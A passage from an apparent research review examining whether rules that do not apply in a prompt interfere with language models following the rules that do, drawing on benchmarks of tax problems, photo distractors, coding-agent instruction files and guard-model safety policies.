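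This is good evidence that irrelevant rules do more harm than the same amount of other text. It is weaker evidence of interference as defined here, because a form full of zeros still requires some work. The prompt requires the model to calculate every blank field, so it may have to add three zeros, enter the total and carry it to the main form. Placeholder text requires no such work, so some of the difference between forms and placeholders could come from load, as with the pharmacy's allergy rule. A cleaner experiment would add forms headed "complete only if you are self-employed" for a taxpayer who is not.

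Baseline accuracy was also low. On the easiest tax problems, without a worked example, it was 1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 42 percent for GPT-4o and 72 percent for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Accuracy of 1 percent can hardly fall, so the results for the stronger models are more informative. Current models would presumably start much higher, and the size of the effect on them could be quite different.

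### How irrelevant rules lead to wrong answers

An irrelevant rule might cause an error because the model acts on it, or because it leads the model to make a mistake with the rules that do apply. Zhou and colleagues measured precision, the share of the rules used by the model that were relevant to the problem, which should help to distinguish these causes. Precision was 1.00 for every model and difficulty level on airline fees and tax, but averaged about 0.50 on the basketball rules.

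If the tax score is right, the models never applied an irrelevant tax rule, yet irrelevant tax forms made their answers worse. Both can be true because an answer is correct only if every step is. On tax problems of medium difficulty, o1-preview had perfect precision, used 98 percent of the relevant rules and carried out about 95 percent of its steps correctly, but only 28 percent of its final answers were right. Extra forms could interfere by making a model skip a line or add two figures wrongly, even if it never applied an irrelevant rule.

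However, the perfect score is probably an artefact of how the researchers read the answers. For tax and airline problems, GPT-4o copied the figures from each response into a fixed template based on the correct calculation. If a model used an irrelevant rule, the template would most likely record a wrong number, not an extra rule. For basketball, GPT-4o went through a list of all the rules and judged whether the response had used each one. All six models scored exactly 1.000, including one that got 1 percent of the easiest tax problems right, as we would expect if the method cannot detect irrelevant rules.

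Zhou and colleagues explain this differently: the airline and tax rules are clear and easy to tell apart. One of their own examples makes this hard to accept. For a bag that is both overweight and oversized, the airline charges only the higher fee, $200, but the model added the $30 oversize fee as well. Although Zhou and colleagues class this as a failure to recall the rule about taking the higher fee, and airline precision was still 1.00, one could equally say that the model charged a fee that did not apply.

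The basketball score could be wrong in the other direction, because a judge working through a checklist may count a rule as used when the response mentions it only to reject it. But some of the confusion is certainly real. In one problem, a team's payroll was $140,000,000, just below the league's salary cap of $140,588,000. Teams below the cap may use one exception to sign a player, worth up to about $8 million in the first year, and teams above it may use another, worth up to about $12.8 million. The model used the exception for teams above the cap. Using one exception in place of the other is over-application, and it also breaks the target rule. Four of the five basketball rules with the lowest precision had a close substitute of this sort.

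We would expect on-topic rules to cause this kind of mistake, but the basketball problems do not prove that they did, because every prompt contained the full set of rules. Without the neighbouring exception in its prompt, a model might have chosen correctly or made some other error.

### Removing the rules

An experiment on photographs did remove the competing rules. *SADL* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a photograph, its main subject and a list of the other objects in it, and asked which objects distract from the subject. An object counts as a distractor if it meets at least one of five criteria, such as having a striking colour or standing close to the subject. Three exclusion rules override these criteria. An object is not a distractor if the subject is holding or wearing it, if it is ordinary background, or if the subject's activity depends on it, such as the chair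 a person is sitting on.

None of the three exclusion rules applies to a true distractor, so these rules are on-topic inapplicable rules for such an object. The researchers asked each model to classify the objects with these rules in the prompt and then without them. The table shows the share of true distractors that each model identified.

| Model | With the exclusion rules | Without them | Gain |
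|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 89% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 87% | 33 points |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 90% | 33 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 46% | 92% | 46 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 78% | 44 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 20% | 32% | 12 points |

These effects are very large for three short rules, and over-application is clearly the cause here. With the rules in the prompt, the models wrongly marked many true distractors as excluded. When the rules were removed, the first four models in the table correctly relabelled 91 to 97 percent of those objects as distractors. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models judged whether an object was plausible in the scene, while the rules concern its relation to the named subject. Removing the exclusions helped Pixtral much less, because it often failed to detect that an object met any of the five criteria.

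Some of the gains do not reflect better judgement, though. The dataset also contains 1,938 objects that look like distractors but should be left unlabelled under an exclusion rule. Without the rules, a model has no basis for excluding them, and the results of the removal test do not include how many it mislabelled. People who did the full task identified 79 percent of the true distractors. GPT-4.1 identified more than that without the exclusion rules, probably because it labelled too many objects as distractors.

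Removing the rules raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 7,378 true distractors by 24 points, or about 1,750 more correct answers. With the rules, it correctly recognised 61 percent of the protected objects, or about 1,180. Even if it got all of those wrong without the rules, it would still give several hundred more correct answers across these two groups. This estimate leaves out the 5,301 objects that are neither distractors nor protected, for which the removal test gives no figures.

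The conditions are also rather vague. One exclusion covers background objects that are "too small or numerous to compete individually", and the two main annotators agreed on whether an object was a distractor only 77 percent of the time. The pharmacy's rule about expired medicine is much less open to interpretation, so a result about photographs is not a good reason to expect a loss of 30 points in the pharmacy's case.

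### When more rules apply as the list grows

The longest lists come from *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, October 2026), which collected 3,200 instructions from the files that programmers write to guide coding agents. Most such instructions make no sense for a written reply, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote 2,560 of them as instructions to use a particular rare word, which a program can check. Four fifths of the rewritten instructions apply to only one of six formats (one might begin "When the reply is an email"), and the rest apply to every reply. The other 640 instructions kept their original wording and applied to nothing in the experiment.

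Liu and colleagues put between 5 and 3,200 of these instructions in the system prompt and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for replies of 900 to 1,200 words. There were 60 writing tasks, ten in each format. Every larger file contained all the instructions in the smaller ones, so they could track the same rules as the file grew. They tracked the 12 to 16 applicable rules in each 40-item file, using three separate pools of instructions. The table compares compliance with those rules in the 40-item file and when the whole pool was in the prompt.

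| Size of the whole pool | Haiku 4.5, 40 items | Haiku 4.5, whole pool | Sonnet 5.5, 40 items | Sonnet 5.5, whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 11% | 55% | 31% |
| 800 | 29% | 4% | 47% | 7% |
| 3,200 | 27% | 5% | 91% | 5% |

Sonnet's fall from 91 to 5 percent is the most dramatic result in this literature. The required words appear by chance in about 2 to 5 percent of cases, so the rules had practically no effect when the prompt contained 3,200 instructions. But the 91 percent starting point is unusually high. Sonnet started at about 50 percent in the other two pools, which put different rules in the 40-item file.

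According to the abstract, irrelevant rules reduce compliance. The experiment cannot establish this, because the number of applicable rules grew along with the number of inapplicable ones. The 512 general instructions apply to every reply, as do about 341 of those tied to a format, for a total of 853 applicable rules, or 27 percent of the pool. A model given the whole pool has sixty times as many rules to follow as with 40 items.

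The model could not have followed all the instructions. A third of the rewritten instructions require it to use a given word two or three times. If half of those require two uses and half require three, following every instruction takes about 1,280 uses of rare words, but the reply can be at most 1,200 words long. In the benchmarks where every rule applies, competition between rules for the same text explained much of the decline, and that competition is far worse here.

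Competition for space in the reply still cannot explain the whole result. With 200 instructions from the largest pool, Sonnet followed about 24 more rules than chance would produce. With all 3,200, it followed only 4 more than chance, although it had already shown that it could fit 24 rare words into a reply of that length. Something else must have made it follow fewer rules overall. It might be the length of the file (over 100,000 tokens), the number of applicable rules, or the difficulty of finding them among the others. A filler control would have helped to separate these.

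The models followed rules meant for other formats only 2 to 5 percent of the time, which is about the chance rate. In the 40-item file from the largest pool, Sonnet followed nearly all the rules that applied and almost none of the others. With the whole pool in the prompt, it followed hardly any rules of either kind. It was much easier to tell which rules applied than in the photograph experiment, because each rule named a format and the user stated which one they wanted.

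Liu and colleagues also tested 452 of the rules alone, on six tasks each. On average, Haiku followed these rules 58 percent of the time and Sonnet 80 percent. When the same rules appeared with others, compliance was 7 to 66 points lower in 45 of 48 combinations of model, pool and file size. In the other three, all with files of 40 items or fewer, compliance was the same or up to 14 points higher. So a short list does not always reduce compliance, although the comparison again includes other rules that apply.

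The materials would support a much better test. For an email, Liu and colleagues could keep the applicable rules in the 40-item file and add only the 1,707 rewritten rules that belong to other formats. This would increase the number of inapplicable rules while keeping load the same. Adding only the 640 original instructions would also be informative, but the file sizes they chose don't isolate that change, because the step from 1,600 items to the largest file also adds about 320 applicable rules.

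### Rules that apply one at a time

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stress test that is closer to a real assistant's situation. The researchers added between one and twenty guardrails to the system prompt of a text adventure game about pirates. Each guardrail required specific text under a particular condition, and prepared user messages triggered the guardrails one at a time during the conversation. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each combination of model and number of guardrails. Success rates for all five models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of guardrails increased.

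On a typical turn the user has triggered one guardrail and the others are idle, just as most of the pharmacy's rules are idle when someone reports an overdose. But the result is weaker evidence of interference than it looks, because a conversation counted as a success only if the model followed every guardrail in it. A model that followed each triggered guardrail 80 percent of the time would succeed in only about 1 percent of conversations with twenty, even if the idle guardrails did no harm.

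Mu and colleagues report only the success rate for whole conversations, but scores for individual turns could show whether idle guardrails interfere with the one that applies. Lower compliance on a turn with nineteen idle guardrails than with none would be evidence of interference, provided the comparison also controlled for the length of the conversation, because with twenty guardrails the last trigger comes after nineteen earlier exchanges. Comparing only the first triggered turn in each conversation would avoid this problem. Simple programs had already checked each response, so the analysis would have needed no new data.

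### Which comparisons the studies made

The table shows which parts of the four-condition test each of the five studies ran.

| Study | Without the extra rules | Filler | Off-topic rules | On-topic inapplicable rules | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, RuleBench | Yes | No | No | Yes, 2 or 30 | A lone rule can give away the answer |
| Zhou and colleagues, tax forms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Forms of zeros may still need filling in |
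| Nguyen and colleagues, photographs | Yes | No | No | Yes, 3 | No figures for protected objects after removal |
| Liu and colleagues, writing tasks | Yes, for 452 rules | No | Never separately | Never separately | Applicable rules increase too |
| Mu and colleagues, adventure game | Yes, one guardrail | No | No | Idle on most turns | No scores for individual turns |

Only the tax experiment has a filler control, and none of the five experiments compares on-topic with off-topic rules. They therefore support the claim that inapplicable rules can do harm much more strongly than the claim that rules on the same subject do the most harm. The evidence for the second claim is indirect. Models confused neighbouring basketball exceptions, had more trouble with family rules that look alike, and misapplied exclusions about the objects they were judging, but they had no difficulty ignoring rules for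 other formats. However, these tasks also differ in how hard the conditions are to check, which could produce the same pattern whatever the subject of the rules.

Research on distracting instructions in general does not fill this gap. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), for instance, describes a test that inserts fragments resembling instructions, such as a hint about output format, into a text the model must translate or polish. The model should ignore these fragments because they are part of the text. An inapplicable rule in a system prompt, by contrast, is a real instruction from the developer, and the model has to read the rule's condition before setting it aside.

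RuleBench contains most of what a researcher would need to compare on-topic and off-topic rules directly. The researcher could take a question about family relationships and add thirty family rules in one version and thirty rules about harmful text, matched for length, in another. Using the same two sets of rules with a question about harmful text would make every added rule on-topic for one question and off-topic for the other.

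## Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits the files of a software project and runs commands there, often for dozens of steps on one task. It starts each session with no memory of the project, so programmers keep a plain-text file of instructions in the project, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. Unlike the lists in the experiments above, these files contain rules that people wrote for their own work, at the lengths they use in practice.

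A coding agent receives the whole instruction file whatever the task. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,310 rules from 83 projects. They include rules to name constants in capital letters, specify a version for every external library, and make new users verify their email address before their accounts become active. An agent fixing a misaligned button needs none of these. Few such rules contain an "if", but they still have conditions. The rule about constants, for example, applies only when the agent writes a constant. Most rules probably do not apply to most tasks, but this is an inference from examples like these, and the true share could vary a lot between projects. Some rules may not fit their project at all. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rule files for the code editor Cursor, traced 28.7 percent of the lines to existing templates.

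A long instruction file may contain more facts about the project than rules. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 25,532 entries from 679 files and put 65 percent of them in a category for such facts, such as where the project stores a password. These facts are closer to on-topic filler than to rules.

### How the files grow

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 individual instructions through the version histories of 1,867 public projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life. A minority of files that grew enormously raised this average a lot. The median file grew by only about 19 percent, and 27 percent of the projects with several versions ended with fewer instructions than they started with. At its last version, the median file had 39 instructions, and one file in ten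 had 131 or more.

The chance that someone deletes an instruction falls by about a fifth with each change to the file that the instruction survives. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow for long enough before and after a rewrite, growth resumed at 4.8 percent per change, compared with 2.8 percent before the rewrite.

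Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and so do not dare to remove it. Fewer than 1 percent of instructions include a reason. People delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and they rewrite files a third less often when the files contain reasons. Another possibility is that people delete bad instructions early and keep the good ones, but a statistical model of that process fitted the data poorly.

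Cai and colleagues found the same imbalance. Of the 511 changes whose purpose they classified, 322 added a rule, 163 modified one and 26 deleted one. In their survey of 99 programmers, 78 percent said they change rules to correct the agent's mistakes, and in the project histories such corrections usually add a rule. A file maintained this way gradually fills with rules about past mistakes, and most of those rules have nothing to do with the next task.

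A growing instruction file doesn't necessarily make the agent worse. Chakrabarti writes that files grow until agents become "non-functional", but cites benchmarks in which every rule applies at once, whereas a file with 39 instructions may impose very little load. The project histories don't support the claim either. Of 1,018 messages that programmers attached to wholesale rewrites, 5 percent mentioned that the file was too long, and none mentioned that it had stopped working.

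### Task success with and without a file

Most experiments on these files measure task success, usually whether the agent's code passes a set of tests. An agent can fix a bug even if it installs software with a different tool from the one it was told to use, and it can follow every rule in the file without fixing the bug. Results about task success are therefore at best indirect evidence about interference.

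Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. The files averaged 641 words, and the longest had about 2,000. The agents' average success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' file than with no file, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 2 points, so the true average effect probably lies between a loss of about 1 point and a gain of about 6. Agents did slightly worse with model-generated files than with no file, but this difference was not significant either.

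These figures show the net effect of everything in the file. If useful facts about a project raised success by several points and irrelevant rules lowered it by nearly as much, the experiment would show almost no change. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no relation between a file's length and the agents' success, but for developers' files that comparison covers only 12 projects.

The files did raise the cost of a task, by 20 to 23 percent on average when a model generated them and by about 19 percent when developers wrote them. The main reason seems to be that the agents followed the instructions. They used an installation tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. Removing the section on testing from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost from 47 to 37 cents per task on the new benchmark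 and barely changed its success rate. This extra work is load if the instructions applied to the task and over-application if they didn't, but it isn't interference in either case.

Zhang and colleagues included files that had little to do with the task. They tested one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, on 58 Python bug-fixing tasks, each of which it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts.

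| File | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Three community files drawn at random | 63.8% |
| Hand-picked good practices | 63.8% |
| Popular community rules | 60.3% |
| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular rules, sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files already in the CLAUDE.md format | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the presence of rules matters much more than their content, perhaps because any set of rules makes the model more careful. If so, irrelevant rules would help. But no single file differed significantly from the baseline, and the conclusion rests on all seven files beating it. If the seven comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 128 times. They share one baseline, however, so a baseline that scored low by chance would make all seven files look good. Even if the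 files did nothing, the condition with no file would come last of the eight about one time in eight.

The paper's next experiment gives some reason to think this happened. The agent solved 60 percent of the same 58 tasks without any rules. Only two of the seven files did better, and four did worse.

The next experiment gave the agent between 0 and 50 rules. Its success rate stayed between 59 and 67 percent and was highest with 50 rules. The rate varied more with which rules the agent got than with how many. With only one rule, it differed by up to 17 points depending on the rule. By the paper's estimate, the tests could detect differences of about 15 points, so they would probably miss a loss of 8 points, the size of the invented effect in the pharmacy example.

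Comparing rules for the same kind of programming with rules for a different kind is a weak test of whether a rule's topic matters. The two results differ by a single task, and a rule can be about Python, like the task, without being about the same subject as the bug.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

The title *Guardrails Beat Guidance* refers to another experiment in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues started with 18 rules and removed one at a time, running 35 tasks for each version. The three rules whose removal lowered success by more than 5 points were all prohibitions, while the four whose removal raised it by more than 5 points were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". Removing a rule against refactoring unrelated code had the largest effect, lowering success by 20 points, or seven tasks.

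With 35 tasks, the 5-point threshold is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. A test without the threshold gave a p-value of about 0.13. One of the three helpful prohibitions, against installing new software, also did badly in a separate test. When the agent received only that rule, it failed 4 of 17 tasks that it normally solved. Chance alone would produce about two failures, and no other rule led to more than four.

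Even a firm result would be better evidence about load than about interference. "Read the test files" gives the agent extra work on every task, while a prohibition on refactoring matters only when the agent is about to refactor. If the pattern held up, it would suggest that prohibitions do fairly little harm when they don't apply.

### Compliance with one rule in a longer file

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how often Claude Code followed a target rule to begin every function it wrote or modified with the comment "// @tracked". A function is a named block of code that does one job. A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the 1,669 functions written without an instruction file had the comment, so the compliance in the other sessions came from the rule.

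In one comparison, the rule stayed at the top of the file while the file's length varied. Compliance was 60 percent with 25 lines, 65 percent with 100, 68 percent with 250 and 64 percent with 500. The differences were not significant, and the slight trend was toward higher compliance in longer files, the opposite of what interference would produce. Moving the rule through five positions in a 250-line file also made no detectable difference.

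This is the best evidence that ordinary files do not cause large losses, because the longer files presumably had more words, more rules that applied and more rules that did not. It is weaker evidence against small losses. In McMillan's simulations, the chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file size was 70 percent. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one, but only by about five to one against an alternative hypothesis of smaller effects. Each condition also had only 50 sessions, and functions from the same session tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 functions provide less information than 500 independent ones would.

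The target rule was easy to follow because it applied to every function, so the agent had no condition to check. The extra text covered the usual range of topics in such files, and no version added similar rules about comments for other circumstances, which the agent might have confused with the target rule. The study's null result therefore concerns mixed, mostly off-topic material. It does not contradict the confusion between similar rules in the basketball problems or the photographs.

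Another of McMillan's results suggests that other instructions had unusually little effect on compliance with this rule. In some sessions, a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Compliance was 64 percent with or without this contradiction. If a direct contradiction has no effect, we should not expect a few hundred lines about other things to have much.

Even the shortest file was added to Claude Code's own system prompt, and the coding-agent prompts that Patsakis and colleagues measured averaged almost 4,000 words. McMillan therefore compared a long input with a somewhat longer one, and any harm that the first few thousand words do would be present in every condition. The longest file had 500 lines, far fewer than the 3,200 instructions that Liu and colleagues took from such files for their writing tasks.

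### Falling compliance within a session

Compliance did fall as a session went on. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6 percent on average, so an agent that started at 80 percent compliance would be at about 63 percent fifteen functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it, but it also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second project.

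The decline varied widely by task. The odds of compliance fell by 17 percent per function when the agent built an analytics page, but there was no overall decline when it added a login system. Compliance also differed by 26 points between building the analytics page and reworking an existing sidebar, a much larger gap than any due to the instruction file.

The number of rules stays the same during a session, so this decline is not interference as defined here. It could come from the growing length of the input, or from the agent copying its own earlier omissions. Existing code may also contribute, since the sidebar's original functions had no "// @tracked" comment and the agent was therefore reading many examples of code that broke the rule. Existing code often breaks a new rule. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of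 a program may use which others, and the code broke 33 of them on the day the programmer wrote the rule.

Cai and colleagues saw compliance decline over a longer period. For each of 160 rules, they measured how much of the code complied before and after someone added or changed the rule. On average, compliance rose from 49 percent beforehand to 76 percent at the moment of the change, then fell to about 65 percent four or five changes later. They suggest that ageing rules and growing context weaken the effect. A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that programmers tend to fix the relevant code when they write the rule and pay it less attention afterwards.

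These results mean that an experiment on interference should control the length of the session as carefully as the length of the file. If a longer file leads the agent to write more functions, or to run more tests between them, average compliance could fall even if the rule is no harder to follow at a given point in the session.

### Removing rules from real files

If rules that do not apply do harm, deleting them should improve compliance with the rules that remain. Chakrabarti tested this on instruction files from 11 projects. Two model judges scored 680 task-instruction pairs across four versions of each project's file.

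| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model that saw reasons for the instructions | 92 | 44.2% |

The projects' own rewrites removed three quarters of the instructions, and compliance fell by almost 5 points. This does not rule out interference, because the judges scored the same pairs for every version, and a version presumably lost points whenever it lacked an instruction the task called for. Any benefit to the remaining instructions was too small to make up for those losses.

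The last version did best. Chakrabarti reports an improvement of 17.7 percent, which is a relative gain over the other shortened files and equals nearly 7 points in absolute terms. The gain over the original file, the comparison that matters for interference, was 2 points. The p-value for the 7-point difference suggests a standard error of about 2 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be chance. Removing 19 of the 111 instructions may have helped the agent follow the others a little, or not at all.

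## Safety policies read by moderation models

A guard model only checks rules, unlike a coding agent, which follows rules while it does other work. Researchers can therefore match each of the guard model's mistakes to a particular rule. Guard model policies also tend to contain many rules on one subject, whereas the instruction files covered a mix of topics.

### How a guard model uses a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the example of a gaming forum that writes a policy on posts about cheating. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy each time it classifies a post, so the forum can change a rule without retraining the model. The forum can ask for just a yes or no, or for the identifiers of the rules that a post breaks. The model returns its reasoning along with its verdict.

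A complete policy nearly always contains rules that are on topic but do not apply to a given post, because the policy must cover every kind of violation on a subject and a single post commits only a few. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide describes ten kinds of spam, from cold promotion to phishing. An unsolicited advertisement for an online course is cold promotion and fits none of the other nine descriptions.

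A guard model follows the target rule when it correctly judges whether the conversation broke that rule. Interference is the accuracy it loses on that judgment when the policy also contains rules that do not apply. The guard must judge those rules too, even if only to find them not broken, so each one adds a little work that it would not add for an assistant.

### The three levels of SafePyramid

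The most detailed evidence comes from SafePyramid, the benchmark of guard models by Zhang and colleagues. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the guard must list every rule the chatbot broke.

At the first level, no rule depends on another. Just under half the rules are "decisive", meaning the conversation contains enough evidence to tell whether the chatbot obeyed them. The other 52 percent are distractors, which are on topic but do not apply.

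The second level keeps all these rules and adds two kinds of rule that modify them. An exception waives another rule in certain circumstances and usually replaces it with a different requirement. A conditional rule makes another rule stricter in certain circumstances. The third level rewrites the policy around an invented regulatory framework, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud. In one framework, a conversation enters "Lapsed Standing" once the chatbot has supplied ready-to-use material and the user has disclosed that their organisation lacks a required registration.

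| Level | Rules per policy | Rules broken per conversation | GPT-5.5, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: independent rules | 16.1 | 5.5 | 54.0% |
| Second: exceptions and conditional rules | 28.7 | 6.3 | 35.3% |
| Third: invented frameworks | 33.0 | 6.8 | 12.9% |

An exact match means the guard listed all the broken rules and no others. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results of the ten general models tested, though Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better at the first and third levels. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 38.6 percent at the first level to 2.0 percent at the second and 0.2 percent at the third.

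Part of this fall comes from having more verdicts to get right. A conditional rule is never a correct answer, because breaking it counts as breaking the rule that it tightens. About 16 rules can therefore be correct answers at the first level, 22 at the second and 23 at the third. If errors are independent, GPT-5.5 judged 96.2 percent of these rules correctly at the first level, 95.3 percent at the second and 91.5 percent at the third. Had it kept its first-level accuracy, it would have matched exactly in 44 percent of conversations at the second level and 42 percent at the third. The larger number of verdicts therefore explains about half of the drop between the first and second levels, but less than a third of the drop between the first and third.

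### A privacy conversation

In one conversation, a user developing a smart-home device wants to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. Over ten turns, the chatbot suggests cloud services, database fields and a short piece of code, while repeatedly advising the user to see a lawyer.

The chatbot broke six of the 17 rules in the first-level policy. One was Rule 4, which forbids code for storing personal recordings when the user is trying to avoid asking for consent. Rule 2, which forbids instructions for scraping voice recordings from public websites, is a distractor because neither the user nor the chatbot mentions such scraping.

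The second-level policy adds 13 rules, including exception 22. This exception waives rule 4 if the user says that a senior technical authority, such as a lead engineer, has mandated the practice, and if the user gives a ticket or tracking number in the same turn. The user says that the lead engineer considers it standard practice, but the user gives no number, so the exception does not apply and the chatbot still broke rule 4.

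A guard that noticed the lead engineer but overlooked the missing number would wrongly treat rule 4 as waived, which is interference. It might also report that the chatbot broke exception 22 by not providing the test wrapper that the exception requires for any code. This second mistake is over-application. Both would come from misjudging one condition.

Exception 22 is an on-topic inapplicable rule as defined here, although SafePyramid does not count it as a distractor. Three exceptions and three conditional rules in this policy have conditions that the conversation does not meet. With the eight distractors, 14 of the 30 rules are inapplicable.

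Some of the official answers are debatable. Exception 20 applies because the user says a boss is pushing for the feature. It waives the rule about database fields but requires a warning that such claims of authority need independent legal verification. The chatbot wrote "Authority claims like that need verification" and told the user to consult a professional, but the answer key still counts the exception as broken. The answers came from a majority vote among three models, and human experts agreed with over 90 percent of those they reviewed. Exact matching requires agreement on every rule, so if the key were correct on 99 percent of individual rules, a perfect guard would still match it in only about 85 percent of first-level conversations.

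### Which rules the models misjudged

At the first level, decisive rules accounted for most errors in every model, often more than 90 percent. Distractors slightly outnumber decisive rules, so a 90 percent share means a decisive rule is about ten times as likely as a distractor to receive a wrong verdict.

One decisive rule forbids the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot said that some people might argue this, but that most academic guidelines rule it out. GPT-5.5 reported a violation, apparently because the words matched, even though the chatbot had rejected the view. In a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on decisive rules, 54 percent were of this type.

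The rarer errors on distractors have a similar cause. One distractor forbids exact deletion deadlines for biometric data. The chatbot suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 treated this as an exact deadline. Overlooked qualifiers explained 58 percent of the sampled errors on distractors.

At the second level, exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models. Models often applied an exception because a phrase resembled part of its condition, although the rest of the condition did not hold. This was the most common cause of GPT-5.5's errors on exceptions, accounting for 43 percent of those sampled. It resembles the confusion between neighbouring basketball exceptions in RuleArena, and it is the clearest sign in SafePyramid that inapplicable rules do harm. Wrongly applying an exception is especially harmful because it also changes the model's verdict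 on another rule.

The first-level errors do not show whether distractors are nearly harmless, because the analysis records only which rule received the wrong verdict. Interference from a distractor is a wrong verdict on some other rule. If a distractor about scraping recordings led the guard to misjudge rule 4, the error would count against rule 4. The only way to detect this is to remove the distractors, but Zhang and colleagues left them in every first-level policy.

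The hidden effect could be large. GPT-5.5 made about 0.6 errors per conversation at the first level. If nine tenths of these concerned decisive rules, it misjudged about 7 percent of the decisive rules and fewer than 1 percent of the distractors. If it would misjudge only 5 percent of the decisive rules without the distractors (an invented figure), and errors are independent, removing the distractors would raise its exact-match score by 13 points, from 54 to about 67 percent, even though the error analysis attributed nine tenths of its errors to decisive rules.

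### Judging one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also ran three models by asking about one rule at a time and combining the verdicts. For this comparison, they report a more lenient score that averages four matching scores of different strictness. In a conversation with six broken rules, an exact answer gets full credit, and an inexact one gets half credit if it misses at most one rule and wrongly reports at most one.

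| Model | Way of judging | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 |

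Averaged over the three levels, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score rose from 23.6 to 52.4, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 54.2 to 55.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smaller guard models have trouble piecing together a full policy, and that the strongest general models have much less trouble.

The first level is the most informative about interference because its rules do not depend on one another. A guard can judge each rule without seeing the others, so the one-rule prompt is close to the "target rule alone" condition of the four-condition test. If the other rules interfered, judging one rule at a time should improve the score. It raised the score by 8.5 points for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and by 2.6 for the smaller one, but lowered it by 6.2 for GPT-5.5.

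Perhaps the other rules help GPT-5.5 distinguish what each rule covers. For example, a policy with separate rules for giving code and for recommending cloud services makes the scope of each clearer. Alternatively, asking about a single rule may suggest that the chatbot broke it, much as a lone rule in RuleBench revealed the answer. Separate scores for missed violations and false alarms would help to decide between these explanations, but the published results do not include them.

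The comparison also changes more than the number of inapplicable rules. Judging one rule at a time removes the other broken rules along with the inapplicable ones, and the model answers yes or no instead of giving a list. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9 percent of cases with the whole policy and 2.1 percent with single rules. The scores leave out refusals, so they cover slightly different sets of conversations.

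Interference isn't needed to explain most of GPT-5.5's first-level failures, because the model got the complete list right in only 47.8 percent of conversations even when it judged each rule separately. Two older guard models did far worse under the same conditions, with exact-match scores of 6.5 percent for DynaGuard-8B and zero for ShieldLM-14B.

The much larger gains at the second level are harder to interpret. A guard at that level must identify which exceptions and conditional rules affect the target rule, and the one-rule prompts already organise the relevant parts of the policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model may have gained 53 points because the prompt left out irrelevant rules, or because the model did not have to find the relevant ones. The organisation seems to matter, because GPT-5.5 did better at the second level than at the first when judging one rule at a time, even though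 the second level is meant to be harder.

A fairer test would keep every rule in the prompt and place each exception directly under the rule it modifies. Any improvement would then come from the arrangement. Deleting the inapplicable rules from that rearranged policy would measure how much harm they do.

Giving the model more time to reason also had little effect at the first level. GPT-5.5 scored higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third. This fits the view that working out how rules affect one another is a separate difficulty from ignoring irrelevant rules.

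### Evidence from models that grade answers

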